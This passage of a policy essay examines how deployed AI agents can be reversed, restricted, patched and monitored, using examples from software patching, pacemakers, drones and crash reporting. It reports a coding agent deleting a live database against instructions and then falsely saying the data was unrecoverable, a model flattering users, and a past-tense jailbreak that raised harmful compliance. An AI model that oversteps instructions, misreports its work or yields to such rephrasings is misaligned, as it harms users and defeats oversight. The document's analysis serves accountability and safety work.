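Banks and online platforms have more experience with reversals. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Alan Chan and colleagues, notes that banks can void fraudulent transactions and that American law lets consumers dispute fraudulent card charges. Chan and colleagues expect some merchants to resist wider use of reversals, because a seller can't plan its stock if agents' orders keep being reversed. Easy reversal could also make developers and users careless, since someone else would bear the cost of their mistakes. They suggest charging users a premium or a share of each loss.

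The agent is a poor judge of whether recovery is possible. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him the data could not be recovered. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered everything.

Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, compares this with a case in which Google's Gemini CLI lost a user's files. The agent tried to move them into a new folder without noticing that its command to create the folder had failed. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in the nonexistent folder. An agent that has misunderstood what it did is likely to repair the damage badly, so Vanlightly recommends backups and recovery controls that work without the agent.

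### Removing permissions first

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that two traditional safeguards, automatic shutdowns and rollbacks, will work well for agents. For an automatic shutdown, someone must specify in advance which events should trigger it, and this is often impossible when an agent acts in new situations. A rollback needs a clearly defined "safe state" to return to, and there may be none after an irreversible action.

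Rolling back an agent doesn't undo the payments it has made or the messages it has sent, but that is no reason to leave a faulty version running. OpenAI was able to restore an earlier GPT-4o without taking back any conversations. The concern about how agents behave in new situations probably applies to restored versions too. For example, a model from October may have been safe only because no supplier was padding its quotes then.

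Chan and colleagues recommend preventing irreversible actions or compensating for the harm they cause. Prevention is a good reason to remove permissions first. The bank can cancel the agent's payment key the morning the accountant raises the alarm, before anyone knows whether the model, the prompts or a dishonest supplier is to blame. The agent can still compare quotes, and the bank can issue a new key if the alarm proves false.

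When an agent is rolled back or loses a capability, someone has to check for unfinished work, since the agent may have placed an order and not yet paid for it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop control that halts them in a safe state, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider difficult for agents.

Large companies already withdraw individual features quickly. In July 2026, Google added a tool to Google Earth that let people generate lifelike images from real satellite and aerial views. Google switched it off within a day, after people made many images that reportedly broke the company's rules (Kitson, 2026, *Google disables AI tool for Google Earth after 24 hours*). The rest of Google Earth stayed available while the company worked on "stronger guardrails" (quoted in TechRadar, *Google pulling Nano Banana from Google Earth after one day*). Meta's photo tool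 for Instagram lasted a week (Stan, 2026, *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*). Hardly anyone could have come to depend on either feature in that time. Taking away the purchasing agent's power to pay will be harder if the manufacturer no longer has anyone who handles payments.

The manufacturer could let the agent prepare payments and have a manager approve them. To estimate the burden of such approvals, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs under different rules. Requiring approval before every change would have interrupted an ordinary run about 1.6 times on average and caught 18 of 29 actions that attackers had induced. A second rule, which also required approval before an agent that had read data contacted an address not on an approved list, would have caught all 29 with almost no extra interruptions.

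All 11 additional catches came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. No real supervisor answered the requests, so the replay can't show how many of them people would have approved by habit. It is safer to completely remove a power the agent rarely needs, such as adding a new payee.

Removing permissions can't help when the harm is in what the model says. GPT-4o flattered its users without using any tools, and a model can also explain something dangerous without them. In these cases, the developer has to restore an earlier version or block the output, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5.

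## Repairing agents in use and the record of legacy software

The manufacturer's purchasing agent can stay in use with a manager approving its payments, but it still accepts inflated quotes. Its maker or owner could repair it in place, which means adding a safeguard or correcting a fault while the product stays in service. Tesla, as the maker, did this with its remote update to Autopilot. The purchasing agent's vendor might add a price check that holds any order costing over 10% more than the last one until a manager has looked at it.

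A repair disrupts customers far less than a recall, and unlike a rollback, it can correct a fault that was there from the start. But a working fix has to exist and reach the owners. Software companies have sent out fixes for decades, and many have never reached the machines that needed them.

### The patching chain

Fixing software with a patch takes five steps. Someone discovers the fault, preferably before an attacker does. The developer writes a patch. Owners receive notice of it, then install it. Finally, someone checks that the patch works on each machine and that nobody broke in beforehand.

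Losses compound along the chain because each link can pass on only what it received. In the invented example below, each percentage applies to what remains after the step in the row above.

| Link | Agents that owners run themselves | Hosted agents |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: serious faults found in time | 90% | 90% |
| Patch: found faults that get a sound patch | 90% | 90% |
| Notice: owners who learn of the patch | 80% | 100% |
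| Installation: informed owners who install it | 60% | 100% |
| Check: installations confirmed to work | 90% | 90% |
| **Agents repaired, for an average serious fault** | **35%** | **73%** |

Only 35% of self-run agents end up repaired, although each step in the process has a success rate of at least 60%. If the developer found every serious fault in time, the share repaired would rise to only 39%. Persuading 80% of informed owners to install the patch would raise it to 47%. Hosted agents are repaired more often because the vendor installs the patch itself and doesn't have to wait for customers to read a notice.

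### Defaults and notices

Windows XP came with a firewall, a program that blocks uninvited connections, but Microsoft left it switched off. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched less than four weeks earlier. The firewall would have protected most home computers if their owners had known to turn it on. Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, turned the firewall on by default and prompted users to accept automatic updates.

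The new default caused some trouble. Microsoft listed about 50 programs that might stop working until the user made an exception for them, and it let companies block automatic delivery of the service pack until April 2005. But the default also protected people who would never have read a security notice. Nobody can say how many infections the firewall alone prevented, because the update changed many other parts of Windows.

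The WannaCry attack showed that telling organisations to install a patch does not ensure that they do. On 12 May 2017, this malicious program began locking the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanding payment to release them. Eight weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry used. In England, the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts, which run hospitals and other services. The health service's technology agency had told trusts in March and again in April to install the patch. According to Britain's National Audit Office, the health department had no formal way to find out whether they had done so.

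Most of the infected health service computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch. Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, and it released an emergency patch for XP only after the attack had begun.

Many owners of software that contained Log4j did not know that the notice applied to them. Log4j is a free component that keeps records for Java programs. In December 2021, researchers disclosed that an attacker could take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a certain line of text. The volunteers who maintain Log4j quickly published a patch, found it incomplete, and published several more that month. But other companies had built Log4j into thousands of products, often several layers deep, and their customers had no list of the components inside.

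The security company Tenable found that the share of computers and other systems with the flaw fell from about 10% in December 2021 to 2.5% in October 2022, but 72% of organisations still had at least one vulnerable system. The flaw had returned to 29% of the systems that had once been free of it, for instance because someone installed another program containing the old component. A US government review board predicted in 2022 that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or more. Cursor's customers were in a similar position when they did not know that its coding agent contained a Chinese model.

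### Deadlines

In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began listing flaws that attackers were already using and ordered civilian federal agencies to fix each one by a set date. The list was meant to keep agencies from spending time on thousands of flaws that would never matter. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the list, attackers had used fewer than 4% of all known flaws.

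Deadlines ranged from a week to six months, according to Dark Reading's *Does CISA's KEV Catalog Speed Up Remediation?*, and three weeks was typical. Agencies had to report their progress, but SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that they faced no penalty for being late. Private companies did not have to follow the list.

Even so, private companies seem to have paid attention to CISA's list. Bitsight (2024), which scans organisations' systems for weaknesses, compared repair times at 1.4 million organisations. The median was 174 days for listed flaws (The Record) and 621 days for unlisted ones (The Register). The list doesn't explain the whole difference, because CISA lists only flaws that attackers are using, and companies would have hurried to fix many of those anyway. Organisations repaired listed critical flaws 2.6 times faster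 than unlisted ones, but the list made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity.

More recent figures are worse. Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which covered more than 13,000 organisations, found that they fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. According to CyberScoop, the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations had more listed flaws to fix. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied over a billion repair records for Verizon's report. Verizon's median is much shorter than Bitsight's, probably because the two studies covered different organisations and measured repairs differently.

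A three-week deadline may also be too late. In CISA's data, attackers began using half of the exploited flaws within two days of disclosure and three quarters within 28 days. An agency that always finished on day 21 would still have been exposed when most of the attacks began.

CISA replaced the directive in June, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack (CISA, 2026). A patch shows attackers where the flaw is, and AI can help them work out how to exploit it. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) gives the new deadlines as 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. The three-day limit applies, for example, to a system open to the internet with a listed flaw that attackers can exploit automatically. An agency that can't patch the system in time can switch it off or disconnect it from the internet instead. In some cases, the agency must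 also check whether anyone broke in before the patch.

Hosted agents sold to the US government will probably have to meet similar rules. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making its matching requirements mandatory by 7 December 2026.

The option to disconnect would work well for agents. A regulator could give owners three days to either install a patch or revoke the agent's credentials, so owners could comply even if the developer had not finished the patch.

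### Repair by court order

In early 2021, hackers used flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email program that many organisations host themselves, to break into servers. They left web shells, small files that let them return and control the server. Microsoft disclosed the flaws on 2 March and released patches. The patches closed the original way in but did not remove web shells that were already there.

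Owners removed thousands of web shells, but at the end of March hundreds remained in the United States. On 13 April, the FBI removed one hacking group's remaining shells with a court's approval. According to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* (2021), agents copied each shell and then sent a command through it that made the server delete the shell. They did not patch the servers or look for other malicious software. Afterwards, the FBI tried to notify the owners by email, or through their internet providers when it had no address.

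The operation reached servers whose owners had not acted on six weeks of warnings. It was about as narrow as a forced repair can be. The FBI knew the exact name and location of each file, and deleting it was unlikely to interrupt anyone's email. Installing a patch would have been riskier, since a failed installation could have left a company without email and with no idea why.

People can reasonably object to the government changing files on private computers without asking first. A judge's approval and a narrow target partly answer that objection, but both would be harder to get for agents. Officials could perhaps delete a known malicious add-on from thousands of agents, but changing the agents' instructions or permissions would mean deciding how other people's businesses should run.

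### The pacemaker update

Some owners decline a repair for good reasons. In August 2017, the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 implanted pacemakers made by Abbott (formerly St. Jude Medical) in the United States. Security researchers had found that someone nearby could send the devices commands, drain their batteries or change the heart's pacing. The update required authorisation from any device trying to communicate with the pacemaker. It counted as a recall under American law, although the pacemakers remained implanted.

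Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. During that time, the pacemaker worked in a backup mode, pacing the heart at 67 beats a minute. CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reproduces the FDA's estimates of what could go wrong, which were based on St. Jude's experience with earlier updates.

| Malfunction | Estimated rate | If all 465,000 patients had the update |
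|---|---|---|
| Update incomplete, old software reloads | 0.161% | About 750 |
| Pacemaker loses its settings | 0.023% | About 110 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | About 14 |

Nobody was known to have been harmed by an attack on one of these pacemakers. According to a 2017 advisory on CISA's website, an attacker would need to be highly skilled and close to the patient, and no code for the attack was publicly available. The worst malfunction the update could cause was a dead pacemaker, which had a 0.003% chance of happening, or about 1 in 33,000. If a patient considers that as bad as a successful attack, and we ignore lesser malfunctions, the update is worthwhile when the chance of a successful attack over the rest of the device's life is higher than 0.003%. Doctors could only guess at the chance of an attack.

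One argument for updating pacemakers is that a failure in a clinic is less dangerous than a failure outside one. For patients who depended on their pacemaker for every heartbeat, the FDA suggested updating it where staff could quickly provide temporary pacing and a replacement device. It advised against removing the devices as a precaution.

About a year later, Leslie Saxon, a cardiologist who chaired Abbott's advisory board on cybersecurity, reported in *Cybersecurity safety communications for implantable cardiac devices* that about 25% of the patients who had visited a clinic since the announcement had received the update. An earlier patch for the home monitors for these devices had reached over 80% of actively monitored patients within two months. Abbott had sent that patch remotely, and a fault in it could not have stopped a pacemaker.

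Doctors disagreed about how to weigh the risks. The Heart Rhythm Society, a professional body, said that some had mistakenly treated cybersecurity risks as merely theoretical. *Connected Medical Technology and Cybersecurity Informed Consent* explains more sympathetically that some doctors may advise patients to go without a patch because its failure rate may be well documented while the risk of attack is unknown. This seems a defensible choice for a patient with a weak heart and no obvious reason to be targeted by hackers.

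The update turned out to be fairly safe. Sophos' *Half a million pacemakers need a security patch* (2018) reported that 0.62% of updates were incomplete, nearly four times the estimate, but that all the affected pacemakers recovered. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study that found no pacing failures. Doctors could not have known this in August 2017, which partly explains the low uptake.

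A company that depends on its purchasing agent has a milder version of the same problem. If an update makes the agent misread suppliers' quotes, the packing line may run out of cartons within days. The vendor can reduce this risk by updating a few customers first and keeping the old version ready to restore, much as the pacemakers reloaded their old software when an update failed.

### Hosted agents and OpenClaw

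The vendor of a hosted agent can add the price check for every customer on the same afternoon, but it can spread a mistake just as fast. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

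OpenClaw is a free agent program that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps. It can work with files, email, calendars and online accounts, usually by calling a hosted model. The model's developer can cut off the agent's access to the model, but only the owner can update the program. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that by May 2026 OpenClaw was the sixth most starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

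OpenClaw's first serious patch came quickly, in late January 2026, and fixed a flaw that let a malicious web page take control of an agent, even if the agent accepted connections only from its own computer. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* dates the public disclosure to 3 February. In early February, the company SecurityScorecard found 28,663 internet addresses with exposed OpenClaw control panels, and Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that attackers could have taken control of 12,812 of the installations. Many were running outdated versions although patches were available, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

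The number of exposed installations then grew very fast.

| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Open to takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Not reported |
| Early February | 28,663 | 12,812 |
| 12 February | More than 135,000 | Not reported |
| Late March | About 500,000 | More than 15,000 |

The January count is from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), the 12 February count from Constantinescu's *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (2026), and the March figures from *ASTELD* (2026). Different teams made these counts with different methods, so the trend is only approximate.

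The share of OpenClaw installations open to takeover apparently fell from 45% in early February to 3% in late March. The drop may reflect new installations rather than repairs, because people who installed OpenClaw in March would normally have started with a patched version. If nobody had repaired any of the 12,812 vulnerable installations from February, and all the new ones were safe, the share would still have fallen to 2.6%. Measuring repairs would require following the same installations over time.

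Owners also had many patches to install. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) counted 602 security advisories for OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 May, or nearly six a day. An owner who updated weekly would have faced about 40 new advisories each time. And because OpenClaw agents can install add-ons and rewrite their own code, a patch that worked on the developers' computers might not work on an agent that has changed itself.

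The sources disagree about how so many agents became exposed. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenClaw accepted connections from the internet by default. Censys found that by default it accepted connections only from the computer it ran on, and *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to faulty configuration, cloud hosting and owners' deliberate choices. If Censys and *ASTELD* are right, a safe default did not prevent the exposure, because owners who wanted to reach their agents from elsewhere opened them to outside connections.

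OpenClaw's developers have since added more safeguards, but not all of them are on by default. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, includes a sandbox for running untrusted code, but owners have to turn it on, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). Microsoft also left the original Windows XP firewall off by default. Turning the sandbox on for everyone would break some owners' setups, as Service Pack 2 did, but it would protect owners who never look at the settings.

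An outside security audit of OpenClaw found 24 flaws, none of them critical, and the developers fixed all those they could act on. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), when an owner revokes a permission, the change must also apply to tasks already running, a lesson that matters for any repair of an agent. Otherwise, an agent that started a long purchasing job on Monday could still be using a permission its owner revoked on Tuesday. The developers put the fixes into a long-term support version as well as the newest release, so cautious owners could get them without adopting all the new features.

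### Repairing a model's behaviour

Most of OpenClaw's flaws were in ordinary code. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* traced 472 of the 602 advisories to the exact code change that fixed the flaw. After such a change, a developer can repeat the original attack to see whether it still works. The fix may be incomplete, as the first one for Log4j was, but engineers know which code to check.

Nobody can point to the part of a model that makes it accept inflated price quotes. The developer can use examples to train the model to query inflated quotes, but it may learn a narrower rule than intended. For example, it might query inflated carton prices but still accept inflated delivery charges.

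Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, demonstrated a gap like this in 2024. They took dangerous requests that models had been trained to refuse and put them in the past tense, asking how people used to make a firebomb instead of how to make one. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, but with 88% when the researchers could try 20 past-tense versions of each. Training another model to refuse past-tense requests closed the gap, but this fix required someone to think of testing the past tense.

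Testing can't fully make up for this. If a repaired model makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. So if the model catches all 1,000 padded quotes in a developer's test, its error rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If suppliers send 500,000 padded quotes a day to companies using the agent (an invented figure), the agent might accept 1,500 of them. The calculation also assumes that the test quotes resemble the real ones, but a dishonest supplier will keep changing the wording until a quote gets through.

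Written instructions have a similar weakness, because they work only if the model follows them each time. *ClawKeeper* (2026) describes a safeguard that owners can add to an existing OpenClaw agent without waiting for the model's developer. It scans the agent's settings for weaknesses and writes security rules into the files the model reads. In one demonstration, an agent that had revealed a password from a local file withheld it once the rules were in place. This repair is useful, but the evidence for this part of ClawKeeper consists of four case studies.

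The vendor can avoid much of this uncertainty by repairing the agent's program instead of its model. The 10% price check is ordinary code that runs regardless of what the model writes, and the vendor can test it with prices just above and below the limit. The check will delay some legitimate price rises, and a supplier could get around it by raising the price 9% every month, which would nearly triple it in a year. The vendor could catch this by also comparing each quote with the price a year earlier.

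## Mandatory monitoring and the record of medical devices

The vendor can compare a carton quote with the price a year earlier only if it has a record of what the agent paid then. Mandatory monitoring is a legal duty to keep such records, report certain events to an outside body, and act on what the records show.

"Monitoring" can mean three arrangements that work at very different speeds. A company may keep its own records. If a manufacturer logs what its purchasing agent does, an accountant may find in December that the agent overpaid in November. Reports to a regulator take longer to be useful, but they can let the regulator see patterns that no single company could. If forty companies report inflated payments by spring, the fault is probably in the agent rather than in one company's suppliers. Live supervision is the fastest, because a person or program watches the agent at work and can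 stop an action before it takes effect, as a bank does when it holds a suspicious card payment.

Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer controls risk once agents act on their own, because it assumes that companies can foresee what their technology will do. They want regulators to become active instead of reactive. This is a good argument for live supervision of large or irreversible actions. But live supervision needs a supervisor who still knows the work, and it misses losses that build up slowly. A carton price that is 2% too high will pass any sensible check, and the loss shows only when someone adds up a year of orders.

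### What existing agents lack

Most proposals for monitoring agents build on *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues. The paper proposed activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that show outsiders when they are dealing with an agent and which one. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan and other colleagues suggested giving each running copy of an agent an identifier, so a supplier could look up who made the agent and whether it had caused trouble before. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* added identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company legally answerable for it.

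Few existing agents have all of this, so a monitoring law would require several additions.

| Addition | What it should contain | Who could add it to the purchasing agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action log | Each tool call, its time and result, the version of the model and prompts, and any human approval | The vendor, or the manufacturer if it runs the agent itself | Contains nothing from before it was switched on |
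| Identifier | The agent's version, the particular copy, and the company answerable for it | The vendor, together with the bank and suppliers that issue credentials | Of little use unless the bank and suppliers record it too |
| Register entry | Who runs the agent, what it may do, and whom to contact | The vendor for all its customers, or each company that runs its own agent | Leaves out anyone who does not sign up |
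| Incident report | What happened, who lost what, which version was running, and what the company did about it | Whoever notices the harm | Depends on someone noticing it and admitting it |

For a hosted agent, the vendor can add a log with an ordinary software update. The log should come from the agent's program, not from the model's own account of its work. A model asked why it chose a supplier will give a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues point out that it may not be true.

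Identifiers take more work, because other organisations have to read them. If the purchasing agent uses the purchasing manager's login, the bank records every payment as the manager's. Giving the agent its own login solves this inside the company. Suppliers outside the company can already check that a visitor is OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, because it signs its requests to websites cryptographically. However, the signature does not identify the customer the agent is buying for, which the supplier would need to know to settle a dispute.

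Regulators have previously required registration for a product that was already in use. In December 2015, the US Federal Aviation Administration told owners of small drones to register and gave existing owners until 19 February 2016. Registration took a few minutes, and nearly 300,000 owners signed up in the first month. A court struck down the rule for hobbyists in 2017, but Congress restored it that year. Most drones must now also broadcast their identity in flight, and owners of older drones can comply by attaching a small module.

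A company that runs its agent on downloaded weights could ignore a register more easily than a drone owner can, because an agent is harder to see than a drone in flight. Chan and colleagues suggested collecting information from the cloud companies and online services that such agents rely on. A bank could also refuse automated payments from any agent without an identifier. This would block payments by agents whose owners the regulator cannot find, although an agent using a person's login would still get through.

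Anyone adding these features today has to choose a format without much official help. Nannini and colleagues list two draft standards relevant in Europe, one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and an international one on logging alone. The standards bodies aimed to finish them by the end of 2026. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The code of practice for general-purpose models mentions identification methods and incident-monitoring tools, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that it does not oblige developers to adopt them. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on agent standards, including identity, in February 2026.

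### How medical device surveillance works

Postmarket surveillance is the duty to collect and report evidence about a product's safety after it is sold. Medical devices have one of the oldest and most elaborate systems, and it applies to devices that hospitals have owned for years. Suppose an infusion pump gives a patient too much of a drug. In the United States, events should unfold as follows:

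1. The hospital reports a serious injury to the manufacturer within ten working days. If the patient died, it also reports to the FDA.
2. The manufacturer investigates and reports to the FDA within 30 days, or within five working days if it must act quickly to prevent serious harm. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody, if a repeat could kill or seriously injure someone.
3. The FDA adds the report to a public database called MAUDE, which receives more than two million reports a year, and its staff look for patterns.
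4. A unique device identifier on the label shows which pumps are involved. One part of the code gives the manufacturer and model, and the other can give the batch or serial number.
5. If the reports leave doubt, the FDA can order the manufacturer to study the device in use, usually for up to three years.
6. The FDA then warns hospitals, changes the instructions, or seeks a recall.

An agent needs the same two-part identifier as a medical device. The first part would identify the version of the model, prompts and tools, and the second would identify the customer's particular copy. Without the first part, a regulator couldn't tell whether forty complaints concern one faulty version or several. The FDA's 2013 rule on identifiers did nothing for implants already inside patients. Insurance claims also generally leave the identifier out, so researchers can't use them to follow a particular device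 model. Records of agents could easily have the same gap.

Reports alone can't show how often a device fails, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many devices are in use. Registries solve both problems for some implants by recording operations. Australia's joint registry records nearly every hip replacement in the country and any later surgery to replace the joint. In 2007 its data showed that DePuy's all-metal ASR hip was failing unusually often. DePuy stopped selling the ASR in Australia in December 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. American surgeons had implanted tens of thousands of these hips while the United States had no comparable national registry.

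A registry of hosted agents would take little extra work, because the vendor already knows how many customers it has and how many orders their agents place. It could report overpayments per thousand orders instead of just a count of complaints.

### How much harm goes unreported

The reporting system misses a great deal. In 1986, the Government Accountability Office estimated that the FDA learned of less than 1% of device problems in hospitals. Congress made reporting compulsory for hospitals in 1990, but reports still arrive late or in the wrong category. A *BMJ* study by Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined over four million reports that manufacturers filed between 2019 and 2022. About 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, and about 9% took more than six months. Lalani and colleagues (2021) found that manufacturers had filed about 23% of reports involving a patient's death under another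 category, such as malfunction.

The power morcellator shows how long a serious harm can go unreported to the FDA. Surgeons use this tool to cut up tissue and remove it through a small incision, often to treat fibroids, which are benign growths in the uterus. If the patient also has an undetected cancer, the blades can spread it. The FDA cleared the first morcellator in 1991. According to the Government Accountability Office, the agency received no report of spread cancer until December 2013, two months after surgeons used a morcellator on Amy Reed, a doctor. She and her husband then campaigned against the device.

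In April 2014, the FDA estimated that about one in 350 women having surgery for fibroids had an unsuspected cancer of this kind, and it discouraged surgeons from using the morcellator on them. Some doctors had known of the danger for years. But a cancer that comes back months after an operation doesn't look like a device fault, and the morcellator had worked as its makers intended. When the FDA later inspected 17 hospitals, it found that staff often did not know the reporting rules.

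Under-reporting delays detection in proportion. Suppose an agent causes λ harmful events a month, a share *p* of them reaches the regulator, and the regulator investigates after *k* reports. The average wait is then:

*k* / (λ*p*)

In a hypothetical case, a fault in an AI agent causes 200 harmful events a month, and the regulator investigates after ten reports. Ten reports would take five months to arrive if 1% of events were reported, and three days if half were. This calculation assumes that the regulator recognises all ten reports as the same fault, which it can do only if the reports include the agent's version.

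Many of an agent's mistakes will be hard to recognize, as the morcellator's harm was and a broken pump is not. A price that an agent has wrongly inflated is easy to mistake for an ordinary increase. The person harmed may also be someone outside the company, such as a job applicant whom a hiring agent wrongly rejected and who has no way to know that software made the decision.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

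Some medical devices already contain AI, although few of them act as independently as an agent. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Health Forum*) found 182 recalls, affecting 60 of the 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had reached the market without a clinical trial.

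The early recalls suggest that regulators should watch a new agent most closely in its first months. The figure probably exaggerates the pattern, because many of the devices were new and any later recalls had not happened yet. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for over 90% of the recalls. The researchers thought investors might be pushing these companies to launch too soon. The difference may also arise because large companies sell more devices and notice more faults.

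A low number of recalls is weak evidence of safety when nobody is well placed to find the faults. Babic and colleagues (2025) studied MAUDE reports on AI-enabled devices and concluded that the existing system could not properly assess their safety. The reporting forms suit a part that breaks on a particular day, but have no good place to describe software that gradually gets worse at reading scans because a hospital's patients have changed. A reporting form for agents would also need a place to describe gradual changes, because agents drift too.

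### Crash reports for automated driving

Regulators have also imposed monitoring on vehicles already on the road. In June 2021, NHTSA ordered makers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report crashes. They had one day to report a serious crash if the system had been on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The agency needed no new law to issue the order, which covered cars that people had bought years before. In 2025, it extended the one-day deadline to five days.

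The first ten months produced 392 reports of crashes involving driver assistance, 273 of them in Teslas. These counts don't show which make was the most dangerous, because Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers learned of a crash only if a customer or the police told them. NHTSA also had no figures for how far each make had driven with the system on. A vendor that logs everything its AI agents do could likewise look worse than a careless competitor because it would detect more of its own incidents.

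Even so, the reports proved useful. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after finding four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or dust while the company's Full Self-Driving system was on. The pattern would have been hard to see if each report had stayed with a different police force.

Companies can also leave things out of their reports. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA did not mention the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, plus $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report. NHTSA could prove the omission because the robotaxi had recorded video, which is a good reason to require logs as well as reports.

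### Logging devices in trucks

American truckers may drive only a limited number of hours before they must rest. For decades they wrote their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From December 2017, most had to install an electronic logging device that connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. The rule applied to trucks already in use, except some with engines from before 2000.

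Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) compared inspection and crash records before and after the change. Compliance with the hours rules improved markedly, most of all at small companies, because many large ones already had the devices. Crashes did not clearly fall, and inspectors caught more drivers at small companies speeding and driving unsafely. The researchers suggest that drivers who could no longer hide extra hours in paper logs hurried to finish in time.

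Tiredness causes crashes, so the rule had a sensible aim. But the device measured hours, and drivers adapted to what it measured. The same could happen if a law required companies to log only payments above $5,000. An agent told to keep the packing line supplied might learn to split a $9,000 order in two. To avoid this, the regulator would have to judge monitoring by the harm it is meant to reduce, which here is the total amount overpaid.

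### Monitoring duties for AI

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California followed in September. No current rule in Europe or the United States would clearly cover the purchasing agent's overpayments.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | When | Would it cover the overpayments? |
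|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The vendor, and to a lesser degree the user | Keep logs, monitor the system, report serious incidents | From December 2027 or August 2028 | No, the agent is probably not high-risk |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The model's developer | Track and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Report critical safety incidents | Since January 2026 | No |
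| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Set up internal monitoring and hire auditors | From 31 December 2026 | No, it sets no duty to report them |

The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as the manufacturer's hiring agent. The vendor will have to build in automatic logging, follow a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and enter it in an EU database. The vendor must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, but within 10 days if someone has died and within 2 days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system.

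The manufacturer's duties are lighter. It has to monitor the hiring agent according to the vendor's instructions and suspend it if a serious risk appears. But Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear obligation to put in place the oversight measures the vendor designed. The vendor and the manufacturer must keep logs for at least six months, so if a rejected applicant complains after eight months, the record of the decision may be gone.

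Hiring agents sold before the cut-off are exempt from all of this until their design changes significantly. The EU treated old medical devices more strictly. When its Medical Device Regulation began to apply in 2021, many existing devices could stay on sale for several years without meeting the new design rules, but their makers immediately had to follow the new rules on surveillance and incident reports. The same approach would suit old agents, because a vendor can report accidents without redesigning the agent.

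The definition of a serious incident may also be too vague to work well. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It reports that companies have criticised many of these terms as unclear. A company also has to establish a link between the AI system and the harm. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this to be hard for agents, because components from several companies may contribute to one failure.

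### OpenAI's unreported incident

Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay" (the law, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Commission has published a form for these reports and says filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

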